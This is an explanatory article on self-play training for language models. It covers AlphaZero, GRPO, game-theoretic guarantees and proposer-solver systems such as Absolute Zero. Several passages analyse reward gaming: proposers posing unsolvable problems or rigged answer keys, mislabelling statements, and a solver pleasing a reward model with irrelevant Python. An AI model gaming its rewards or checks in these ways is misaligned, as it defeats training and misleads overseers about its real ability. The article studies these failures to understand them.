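# Self-play outside zero-sum games: why models that set their own mathematics and coding problems are hard to train

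## Self-play in games, and models that set their own problems

In self-play, a computer program learns by interacting with itself or with copies of itself. The method developed in board games, where it produced programs far stronger than any human Go player. Since about 2025, researchers have tried to apply it to language models in mathematics and programming, where there is no opponent to beat. Usually one model sets problems and another model, or the same model in a second role, tries to solve them. The hard part is getting the setter to produce problems that the solver learns from.

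Both kinds of self-play are forms of reinforcement learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the basic scheme, in which a learner receives an input, produces an output, and gets a reward, a single number that measures how good the output was. An update then adjusts the learner's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs like the well-rewarded ones more likely. Unlike in supervised learning, nobody shows the learner the right output. Often the reward comes only after a long series of actions, such as a whole game, and the training method then has to divide credit and blame among all the actions that led to it.

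### The AlphaZero loop

Samuel's 1959 checkers program could play both sides of the board, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* he found this mode especially good early in learning. By the early 1990s, Tesauro's TD-Gammon had come close to the best human backgammon players after training on games against itself. When people talk about self-play now, most have in mind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random weights and gave it no human games.

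The program uses one neural network, which takes a board position and returns a probability p for each possible move and a number v that estimates who will win. These outputs are quick guesses, and at the start of training they are worthless, so the program runs a search before every move. It plays out 1,600 short simulations from the current position, following moves that have led to good positions so far or that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Each simulation ends at a position new to the search tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the estimate into the record of every move on the path. The moves that the search visited most often are usually much better than the network's first guess. The program picks its move according to those visit counts, then repeats the process from the other side's point of view.

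When the game ends, the rules of Go settle the winner, which the program records as +1 or −1. Every position from the game goes into storage with two labels: the search's move probabilities, π, and the eventual result, z. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p

(plus a small penalty on large weights). The first term pulls the network's forecast toward the actual result. The second pulls its first guess toward the moves the search selected, so the next network can immediately guess moves that the previous one needed 1,600 simulations to find. Searches that start from a better guess find even better moves. The program uses these searches to play another batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

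As a precaution, each new network had to win more than 55 percent of a 400-game match against the best network so far before it could take over generating games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games played by human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of starting training.

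*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the same method as AlphaZero and applies it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each. AlphaZero adds draws, worth 0, and drops the 55 percent test, so it always plays against its latest network. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against Stockfish.

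People still supplied the rules, which set the legal moves, when a game ended and how it was scored. Self-play provided everything else that training needed. Each game produced new positions, so nobody had to write exercises, and nobody had to grade the games because the rules determined the result. The difficulty adjusted automatically, since the opponent improved at the same rate as the player.

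### Training on problems with checkable answers

Language models learn mathematics and programming by a different route. They first learn from a great deal of human text, and then developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked by a computer program, called the verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. For mathematics, the verifier was a simple rule that compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place, with the known one. For programming, the verifier ran the model's code. Apart from some formatting requirements, the reward did not depend on the reasoning that led to the answer. With this training, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition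 for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to mark these answers, because over a long training run a model tends to find wrong answers that such a network scores highly.

The need to check answers automatically also shapes the problems. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, which a program could compare without mistakes. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

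In programming, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs the submitted program, or one part of it, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. Tests take little compute, but they cover only the chosen inputs, so an incorrect program can pass all of them.

Proofs need a stricter checker because they have no final number to compare, and two proofs of the same theorem may look nothing alike. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs as code, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already established. For example, the line `theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b` states that two natural numbers can be added in either order, and proves it using a fact from Lean's library. If that fact is replaced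 with the corresponding one about multiplication, the line no longer compiles. A model that writes Lean can therefore earn a reward of 1 for a proof that compiles and 0 for one that fails, without an answer key or a human reader. However, the compiler cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

### Why a fixed problem set wears out

The update that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary). A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The share of attempts at a problem that the verifier marks correct is the solve rate, s. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong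 one 0, the advantage of a correct attempt works out at √((1 − s)/s) and that of a wrong one at −√(s/(1 − s)). For a group of eight attempts this gives:

| Correct attempts | Solve rate | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
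| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalise |

The update strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. In the top and bottom rows, every attempt's reward equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, even though the verifier graded every attempt correctly. (The formula would divide zero by zero there, but in practice a tiny constant in the denominator makes the result zero.)

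As the model improves, more of its problems move to the bottom row. A problem that it solves 99 times in 100 produces a mixed group of eight attempts only about one time in thirteen. *DAPO* reports that the share of fully solved problems rose throughout training. Its training method therefore keeps drawing problems, discarding those with a solve rate of 0 or 1, until each batch is full. Adding this step to a system that already had the paper's other improvements raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest single gain the paper lists.

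Discarding problems wastes computation, since the model has to attempt a problem before anyone knows that it is useless. In a related approach, the model keeps attempting the same problem until it has both succeeded and failed at least once. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the model's true chance of success. This is 3 attempts when p is 50 percent, about 10 when p is 10 percent, and about 100 when p is 1 percent or 99 percent.

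He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found, in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, that 28 to 45 percent of ordinary training is wasted this way across models of several sizes. They describe this as a share of training batches, but their measure counts the groups within a batch. The figure is surprisingly high because they trained on 500 problems chosen for intermediate difficulty, which should have produced fewer dead groups. Across 245 training runs, the share of dead groups early in training accounted for about 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy. Those runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so the correlation doesn't isolate how much harm the dead groups did by themselves.

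Repeating problems can reduce the variety of a model's solutions as well as the training signal. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a model was trained on one collection of competition problems 20 times, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Its success on those problems kept rising after its accuracy on unseen ones had largely levelled off. The later updates made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, but narrowed the range of correct solutions it produced.

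Whether a problem is "worn out" is a matter of degree. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models only on problems that each model had already solved in eight out of eight attempts. Standard GRPO should have gained almost nothing from these problems, but the larger model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 38.7. This is probably partly because eight successes in a row don't prove a solve rate of 1. A model with a 95 percent chance of success gets all eight right about two times in three, and its next group of attempts may well include a failure. The average rose further, to 41.2, when the researchers instructed the model to write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group, which restored the contrast between right and wrong solutions. The wrong solutions had to be realistic. When the researchers instead took correct solutions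 and changed only the final answer, the average fell to 33.4, lower than before any training.

Solved problems are therefore more useful for training than the formula alone suggests. Their number also grows during training. In a run where Yang and colleagues checked periodically for newly mastered problems, they had found 443 more by step 80. Contrived failures don't help, however, with problems the model has never solved.

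### Letting a model write the problems

The obvious answer is to get new problems at the model's current level. People can write them, but good hard problems take experts a long time, and the required level keeps rising as the model improves. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can keep up, and their system, *Absolute Zero*, trains on programming tasks it makes itself. They also worry, more speculatively, that a model that surpassed human ability might learn little from any task a human could set.

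They let the model write the problems too. This divides the work into two roles. The proposer is the model, or the role, that sets problems; the solver is the one that attempts them. A single network can play both, given different instructions, and the verifier stands between them. To find out how hard a proposed problem is, the system has the solver attempt it n times and takes the average of the marks:

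s = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n, where each r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.

With a fixed problem set, developers only watch the solve rate drift toward 1 as the solver improves. When a model sets the problems, the solve rate can feed into the proposer's reward, so that the proposer learns to set problems the solver gets right some of the time, and harder ones as the solver improves. This would keep the difficulty matched to the solver's ability, as the opponent in Go did without anyone designing it to. But the solve rate also depends on the quality of the marking. A problem with a wrong answer key can have a solve rate of 0 however good the solver is.

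Language models have also followed the first two stages of AlphaGo's development, but Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for programs that play poker and Diplomacy, thinks the parallel fails at the third, self-play. He compared the stages in an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. The original AlphaGo learned first from human games, as language models learn from human text. It then gained a great deal from searching before each move, as language models now gain from long reasoning before they answer. Self-play then took the Go programs far beyond human ability. Language models had no counterpart to it when Brown spoke, and he said many people see it as the next step and perhaps the last one needed for superintelligence. He thinks the analogy fails there because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the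 other's loss, and the guarantee that makes self-play work in such games does not carry over to mathematics.

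## What two-player zero-sum games guarantee, and what is lost outside them

A minimax policy is a way of playing that secures the best result obtainable against the worst-case opponent. To see what such a policy can promise in a two-player zero-sum game, write the first player's winnings as a table A, with a row for each of that player's options and a column for each of the second player's. Players may choose at random, so let x and y be the probabilities that they give to their options. The first player's average winnings are then xᵀAy, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, with finitely many options,

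maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy = minᵧ maxₓ xᵀAy

On the left, the first player commits to x and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. By the minimax theorem, both sides equal a single number, the value of the game, as long as the players can randomise, so committing first is no disadvantage. If both players follow minimax policies, neither can do better by changing alone, which makes the pair of policies a Nash equilibrium. In a game that favours neither side, the value is 0, so a player with a minimax policy doesn't lose on average against any opponent.

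### Rock-paper-scissors

The first player's winnings in rock-paper-scissors are:

| First player's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, every option loses to some other option, so no fixed choice is safe. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) therefore uses it as an example of a game with no equilibrium in fixed choices. The minimax policy is to pick each option a third of the time, which wins, draws and loses equally often against any opponent, for an average score of 0.

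Even in a two-player zero-sum game, some kinds of self-play can fail. The simplest kind trains a new version of the program to beat the latest one, replaces the latest one with it, and repeats. Starting from rock, this produces paper, then scissors, then rock again, so each version beats its predecessor but the program makes no overall progress. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that the method assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats the latest one should also beat all the earlier ones. This assumption is roughly true in some games but badly wrong in others. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited resources among several contests, Balduzzi and colleagues found that ordinary self-play did far worse than training against a mixture of earlier versions.

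Fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951, avoids the problem by having each player choose the best reply to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the last one. Suppose both players open with rock and keep their current choice when another is equally good. They then play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. They never stop cycling, but each run is only three rounds longer than the last, so it becomes a smaller part of the growing record and the shares of each move slowly even out. After 109 rounds the shares are 26 percent rock, 33 percent paper and 41 percent scissors. After 1,306 rounds they are 31, 33 and 36 percent. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that these shares converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options.

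No-regret learning gives a similar result with a short proof. A player's regret is how much more the player would have earned by choosing the best single option in every round so far. A learning rule is no-regret if regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. One such rule, called hedge, gives each option a probability proportional to exp(Q/κ), where Q is the average reward the option would have earned so far and κ is a temperature that falls over time.

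Suppose each player's regret per round is at most ε, and the first player has won u per round on average. Then the second player's average policy concedes at most u + ε per round, because any option that earned more against it would have given the first player regret above ε. By the same argument, the first player's average policy secures at least u − ε against any opponent. Both policies are therefore within 2ε of the best possible guarantee.

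These guarantees apply to the average policy over the whole history, and the current policy can behave quite differently. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) treats the current policy's convergence as a separate and harder problem. Bailey and Piliouras showed that under multiplicative weights, a popular no-regret rule, the current policy drifts away from any equilibrium that mixes all the options. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) builds on their result. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) proves a similar result for CFR, a regret-minimising method, in rock-paper-scissors. The average policy approaches playing each move one third of the time, but the current policy never settles. This is awkward for neural networks, because developers normally keep the latest network and have no simple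 way to average all the earlier ones.

### How far the guarantee goes

In two-player zero-sum games, the average play of AIs that learn by playing each other converges to the minimax policy if they use a suitable learning rule. Brown put this too strongly in a Latent Space interview published in June 2025, when he said that AIs that play each other in these games and learn from their mistakes are "guaranteed" to converge to that policy. He is more careful in his papers. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, claims convergence only for "principled" self-play algorithms, and says that self-play can solve any finite game of this type given enough computing power and memory.

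Hidden information also affects whether self-play converges. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, but can oscillate when players have hidden information, as in poker. Even for Go, the proof concerns an idealised procedure, and no neural network has visited more than a tiny fraction of the positions.

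Self-play can produce a superhuman player that is still far from the minimax policy in the theorem, as an earlier paper from the same group shows. Diplomacy is a board game about the control of Europe in which all players move at once. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used self-play to train a program called DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged 87 percent of the points, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. The researchers then froze DORA and trained a second program only to beat it, and that program won 90.5 percent of its games. A minimax policy would have held any opponent to about half, averaged over both sides.

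So the guarantee is weaker than Brown's word suggests, but it still gives training a sensible goal, because a program that gets closer to minimax play in Go becomes harder for anyone to beat.

### What else Go provides

Nagashima (2019), in *Designing Game of Theorems*, notes that formal mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules and definite results, but theorem proving isn't a two-player game by default. Two provers could race on the same list of known theorems, but the race would add no new problems. If the list holds 100 theorems and the real aim is to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has done, Nagashima expects progress to stop once a prover can handle all 100. The gap between those theorems and the conjecture is too large for small improvements to show up in the score.

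In Go the opponent supplies those, at the right level. Balduzzi and colleagues explain why the level matters using the Elo model, the standard rating system in chess. If f is a player's rating, the chance that v beats w is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α sets the scale. The learner improves by following the slope of p, which is α·p(1 − p) for each point of rating. Against an equal opponent p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25α. Against an opponent it beats 99 times in 100, the slope is about 0.01α, some 25 times smaller. A copy of the learner always sits close to the steep part of the curve. The same product, p(1 − p), governs how much a model can learn from a problem with a right and a wrong answer, which is why a fixed problem set wears out.

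Finally, a Go program is rewarded for winning games, which is also what people want it to do. Brown points out that the goal is less clear-cut even in poker. A minimax policy won't lose to anyone on average, but it wins less money from a weak player than a policy that exploits that player's habits would, and an exploiting policy has weaknesses of its own. Developers of poker programs chose the minimax policy, which is conveniently also the one that self-play is meant to find.

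### Shared interests and private conventions

When players want some of the same things, the first problem is that a game can have many equilibria. Zero-sum games can have many too. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) studies games where a range of policies reach the same value but behave quite differently. This does little harm in a two-player zero-sum game, because each minimax policy guarantees a player at least the game's value on average, whatever the opponent does. Two players can therefore learn different minimax policies separately and still get that value on average when they play each other.

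Cooperative games don't work this way. In a simple example from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and each gets a point if their choices match. Any matching choice is an equilibrium, since neither player would gain by switching alone. A program training with itself soon settles on one lever and earns the point every time. When paired with a separately trained copy, it almost always fails because the copy has settled on a different lever.

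Now suppose that one lever gives a reward of only 0.9. Self-play avoids it because the others give more. For strangers it is the best choice because it is the only lever they can tell apart from the rest. If both choose it, they earn 0.9, whereas if both pick at random among the other nine, they earn 0.11 on average. Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, finds the 0.9 lever by randomly relabelling the game for each player during training, which makes an agreement such as "always the third lever" useless.

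They tested the idea on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Programs trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 with the partner they had trained with, and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. They had invented private conventions. One program used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Shuffling the colours during training raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. Adding a further training task, in which the program had to predict which cards were playable, raised it to 22.07, with almost no loss in self-play. (The prediction task without the shuffling gave 17.65.)

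Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot scored 20.99 with other runs of its own design, so bots can play well with each other without being much use to people. The effect also appears in simpler games. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 separate self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi, where runs that had settled on different conventions failed when paired.

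Full Diplomacy mixes competition and cooperation. It has seven players, and the total score is fixed, so it is still zero-sum. But with more than two players, two of them can gain together at a third's expense, and nobody gets far without allies. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on this version too, without human games and without communication between players. They then placed single programs at tables with six copies of another, where equal skill would give a seventh of the points, or 14.3 percent:

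| One copy of | Against six copies of | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | The first DORA | 3.2% |

Each program did badly as the outsider, even when the other six came from the same training method with a different random start. In Diplomacy, one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so a player used to different habits repeatedly fails to match the others' orders. More training of the same sort wouldn't obviously help. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that self-play no longer guarantees good results with humans once a game involves cooperation, even with infinite computing power. For example, they wrote, a program that learned to communicate by playing with itself would almost certainly not end up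 speaking English.

The group solved this by bringing human behaviour back in. Their next program, Diplodocus, maximised its reward minus a penalty, λ times the distance between its policy and one trained to imitate people. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The larger λ is, the more the program copies people rather than pursuing points. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Brown told Latent Space that he had come to Diplomacy expecting to compute an equilibrium policy as in poker, and found that it "actually doesn't work", because a player has to adapt to the others.

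### Problem-setting as a zero-sum game

Setting problems can look closer to Go than to Diplomacy, since it is easy to turn into a two-player zero-sum game. If the solver earns its solve rate, s, and the proposer earns 1 − s, their rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting half a point from each makes them add up to 0 without changing either player's incentives. The minimax theorem then applies if, for example, there are finitely many problems and possible answers.

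Write s(q, π) for the solve rate of a solver with policy π on problem q. Suppose that the proposer can write at least one problem, u, that no solver can get right, so that s(u, π) = 0 for every π. Then:

1. Posing u earns the proposer 1 − 0 = 1, whatever the solver does. No problem can earn more than 1, so posing u is optimal against every solver.
2. The value of the game is therefore 1 to the proposer and 0 to the solver.
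3. When the problem is u, every solver policy earns 0. Each one is as good a reply as any other.

It follows that u and any solver at all form a Nash equilibrium. The solver could be an excellent mathematician or a program that answers "7" to everything. A small table with invented solve rates shows what the one bad problem does. The entries are the proposer's earnings:

| Problem | Weak solver | Strong solver |
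|---|---|---|
| Routine exercise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competition problem | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Unsolvable problem | 1 | 1 |

Without the bottom row, this game would be a good training scheme, because the proposer would choose the competition problem and the solver would have a strong incentive to improve. With the bottom row, the game still has an equilibrium, but the proposer chooses the unsolvable problem and the solver gains nothing from getting better at mathematics.

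Unsolvable problems also stop learning under GRPO. When every attempt fails, the solver's advantages are zero, so it doesn't change. Once all the proposer's problems are unsolvable, it earns a reward of 1 for each, so its advantages are zero as well.

Unsolvable problems are easy to write. A false statement in Lean has no proof, and a question that leaves out a necessary fact has no definite answer. Even when the question is good, a wrong answer key can cause correct answers to be rejected. A nearly unsolvable problem works almost as well for the proposer. If no solver of the available size can succeed more than 1 percent of the time, the proposer can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0.99, and the solver can affect only the remaining 0.01.

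This problem doesn't arise in Go because both players have the same task. A Go player has to win from a position that its own moves helped create, and it can't win by making the game impossible for everyone. But a proposer can win without being able to solve anything. Balduzzi and colleagues limit their theory of self-play to symmetric games, in which swapping the players only reverses the result. A game between a proposer and a solver is not symmetric, even if one network plays both roles, because the roles have different tasks and rewards.

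### What happened when researchers tried it

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this game for following instructions instead of mathematics. One small model wrote requests as the proposer, called the "Challenger", and answered them as the solver. A separate reward model, trained to score answers, graded them. The proposer's reward was minus the solver's average score. The paper's sample requests drift in the direction the derivation predicts. After 500 rounds of training, the model wrote a question about how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. After 1,000, it wrote a request for instructions to build a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it wrote a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

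Kuba and colleagues report that in some experiments play eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". The solver also contributed by learning, with one reward model, to answer most requests in Python, even when that made no sense. They were already using a KL penalty, similar to the one in Diplodocus, to stop the proposer from writing meaningless strings. They then had the original model rate the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale and added the rating to both players' rewards. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The game was no longer zero-sum, because both players now gained from a clear request with a helpful answer.

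The pure zero-sum version still did well over the length of training used in the main comparison. It won 40.1 percent of comparisons against the original model, while the version with the quality rating won 40.6 percent and a model trained in the ordinary way on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9 percent. (The original model would win a third against itself, with another third tied.) The derivation shows where the incentives lead, but a worthless equilibrium does no damage until training gets near it. A pretrained model starts out writing mostly sensible requests, and a short run with a strong penalty may never reach that equilibrium.

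This is also the best reading of a more recent system, *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a proposer to write a true statement about an image and then a false one that differs from it as little as possible. A solver has to say which statements are true. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver does badly, with a bonus for keeping the two statements similar. The paper reports gains in visual reasoning across several kinds of test. It also proves that the game has a Nash equilibrium, from which Qiu and colleagues conclude that the training framework is stable.

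A proof that an equilibrium exists does not establish that training reaches it, as rock-paper-scissors shows, or that it is worth reaching. There is reason for doubt here because nobody checks the proposer's labels. The proposer can take a true statement, reword it slightly without changing the meaning, and label the result false. A solver that looks carefully at the image is then marked wrong for calling the reworded statement true, and the proposer also collects the closeness bonus. The reported gains are evidence that the proposer did not do this much during that training run, but they don't show what it would do at equilibrium.

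*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that enough self-play should lead to superhuman play in Go and chess, but that in the game between proposer and solver, a sufficiently capable proposer has several dominant strategies (ones that are best whatever the solver does) that leave the solver with nothing useful to learn. The analysis assumes a reward that turns negative when every attempt fails, so penalising unsolvable problems does not by itself remove the difficulty.

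### Rewarding the proposer for success

If the proposer instead earns s, like the solver, it does best by setting problems the solver always gets right, such as "What is 1 + 1?" Both players then earn the maximum reward of 1, so neither can gain by changing its strategy. All eight attempts succeed, so the advantages are again zero and learning stops.

This version is a cooperative game, so it can also produce conventions like those in Hanabi. For example, if the proposer writes the answer key, it can ask questions with no sensible answer and always give 7 as the key. A solver that learns to say 7 will then score perfectly, and an observer who sees only the solve rate would think the pair was very successful.

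More generally, a reward that always rises with the solve rate pushes the proposer toward trivial problems, while one that always falls pushes it toward impossible ones. Researchers have therefore tried rewards that peak in between, and games redesigned so that the proposer is rewarded only if someone solves the problem. Brown's example shows why removing impossible problems would not be enough.

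He asked Latent Space's listeners to imagine self-play in mathematics as one model posing very difficult questions and another trying to solve them. The first model could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers. That question is clear and has one right answer, which a computer can check instantly. It was also very hard for the language models of the time. But a model that spent its training on long multiplication would not be making progress in the direction anyone wanted.

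Brown introduced the example as a case outside two-player zero-sum games, although he also described it, correctly, as being like one. The guarantee carries over in the narrow sense that this game has a minimax policy. But Go's reward also matched what people wanted, and a proposer's reward for difficulty doesn't. When a host asked what the new objective should be, Brown called it a good question and said that a lot of people were thinking about it.

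## The proposer-solver loop, step by step

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, is a good example for following a complete training round because its tasks are small and several later papers build on it. One language model plays both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. Every task is built from a short Python program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to work out the rest.

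### One round of training

Training starts from a single triplet, whose program simply returns its input. Before any learning takes place, the model writes more of them until a store holds 256. For the two task types in which the proposer writes a new program, a round then goes as follows:

1. The system draws six triplets at random from the store and shows them to the proposer, with instructions to write something different that takes long, multi-step reasoning.
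2. The proposer writes a program and one input for it.
3. Python runs the program on that input, and whatever comes back is the true output. The system throws the proposal away if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned module or gives a different result on a second run.
4. The solver makes eight attempts at each surviving task, which gives the solve rate, s.
5. The proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. A proposal that fails the checks in step 3 also counts as badly formatted.
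6. A joint update changes the model's weights, using the rewards from both roles.

The second run in step 3 is meant to catch programs that behave randomly. It would miss a coin-flipping program half the time, but the ban covers Python's `random` and `datetime` modules, the easiest ways to write one. The system stores valid triplets even if the proposer got no reward for them. When a batch has too few valid new tasks, the system fills it with stored ones.

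The solver trains on only one attempt per task, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. The system therefore compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, then divides by the standard deviation. There are two roles and three task types, with 64 responses for each combination. Suppose the solver gets 48 of 64 tasks right, earning a reward of 1 each, and answers the other 16 wrongly but in the correct format, earning −0.5 each. The average reward is 0.625, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A task that the solver always gets right still contributes to the update, as long as the solver fails at another task of the same type in the batch. The drawback is that success at an easy task counts for as much as success at a hard one.

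### Three tasks from one program

Take this program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > total:
            total = total + n
    return total
```

The function goes through a list and adds a number to the total only if that number is larger than the total so far. Given [3, 1, 4], it adds the 3, skips the 1, adds the 4 and returns 7.

In a deduction task, the solver receives the program and the input [3, 1, 4] and has to predict the output, 7. It can't run the code, so it has to trace the steps in words.

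In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and the output 7 and has to find an input that produces it. The original list is one answer, but [3, 4] and [7] also work. Python runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that returns 7, so the solver can submit an easier input than the original list.

In an induction task, the solver has to write the program itself. The system takes an existing program from the store, and the proposer writes ten inputs and a message to the solver. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and its program has to reproduce the outputs of the hidden pairs too. Suppose the visible pairs include [3, 1, 4] → 7, [2, 2] → 2 and [1, 2, 4] → 7. A solver might guess that the program adds up the first number and every later number larger than the one before it. This guess fits all three pairs, but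 on the hidden input [5, 1, 3] it returns 8, while the real program returns 5.

The proposer includes a message because infinitely many programs fit any set of examples. The prompt tells the proposer not to put the code in the message, which can otherwise take any form. One message printed by Zhao and colleagues describes the whole procedure in words, so the solver has to do little more than translate it into code. Another contains only a request to work out the rule.

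### Why Python is easier than open mathematics

A new problem in open mathematics needs an answer key, and one written by the proposer may be wrong. R-Zero, in which a model also generates its own questions, treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct. *SPICE* (2025) contrasts this with Absolute Zero, which checks answers against true program outputs. An Absolute Zero proposer can therefore write a program that it couldn't trace itself, and the answer key will still be right.

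Using Python also rules out the strictly unsolvable problems that ruin the zero-sum version of the game. Every deduction task that passes the checks has an answer, and every abduction task has at least one, the input that the proposer wrote. A task can still be impossible in practice if the solver has to find the input to a function that scrambles data in a way that is practically impossible to reverse. The banned modules include `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which provide such functions. Zhao and colleagues present the ban as a safety measure, but it also makes such tasks harder to write. A proposer could still write its own scrambling function in ordinary Python.

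These checks matter because self-play without a filter on the proposer's tasks collapsed irreversibly in the experiments of *Survive or Collapse* (2026), whatever the reward.

### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. Their overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the "Coder" versions had extra training on code before self-play began. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

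| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | +13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | +3.2 |

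(The averages for the ordinary 14B model are calculated from its scores on the individual benchmarks.)

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, even though the tasks were all about Python programs. That is surprising, because models that other teams trained on human-written coding problems gained on average only 0.65 points in mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. The trend is clear among the coder models, but the ordinary 14B model gained only one point more than the ordinary 7B model. The 14B coder model also started more than eight points behind the ordinary 14B model in mathematics and finished about one point ahead, so a good part of its 13.2-point gain was probably catching up.

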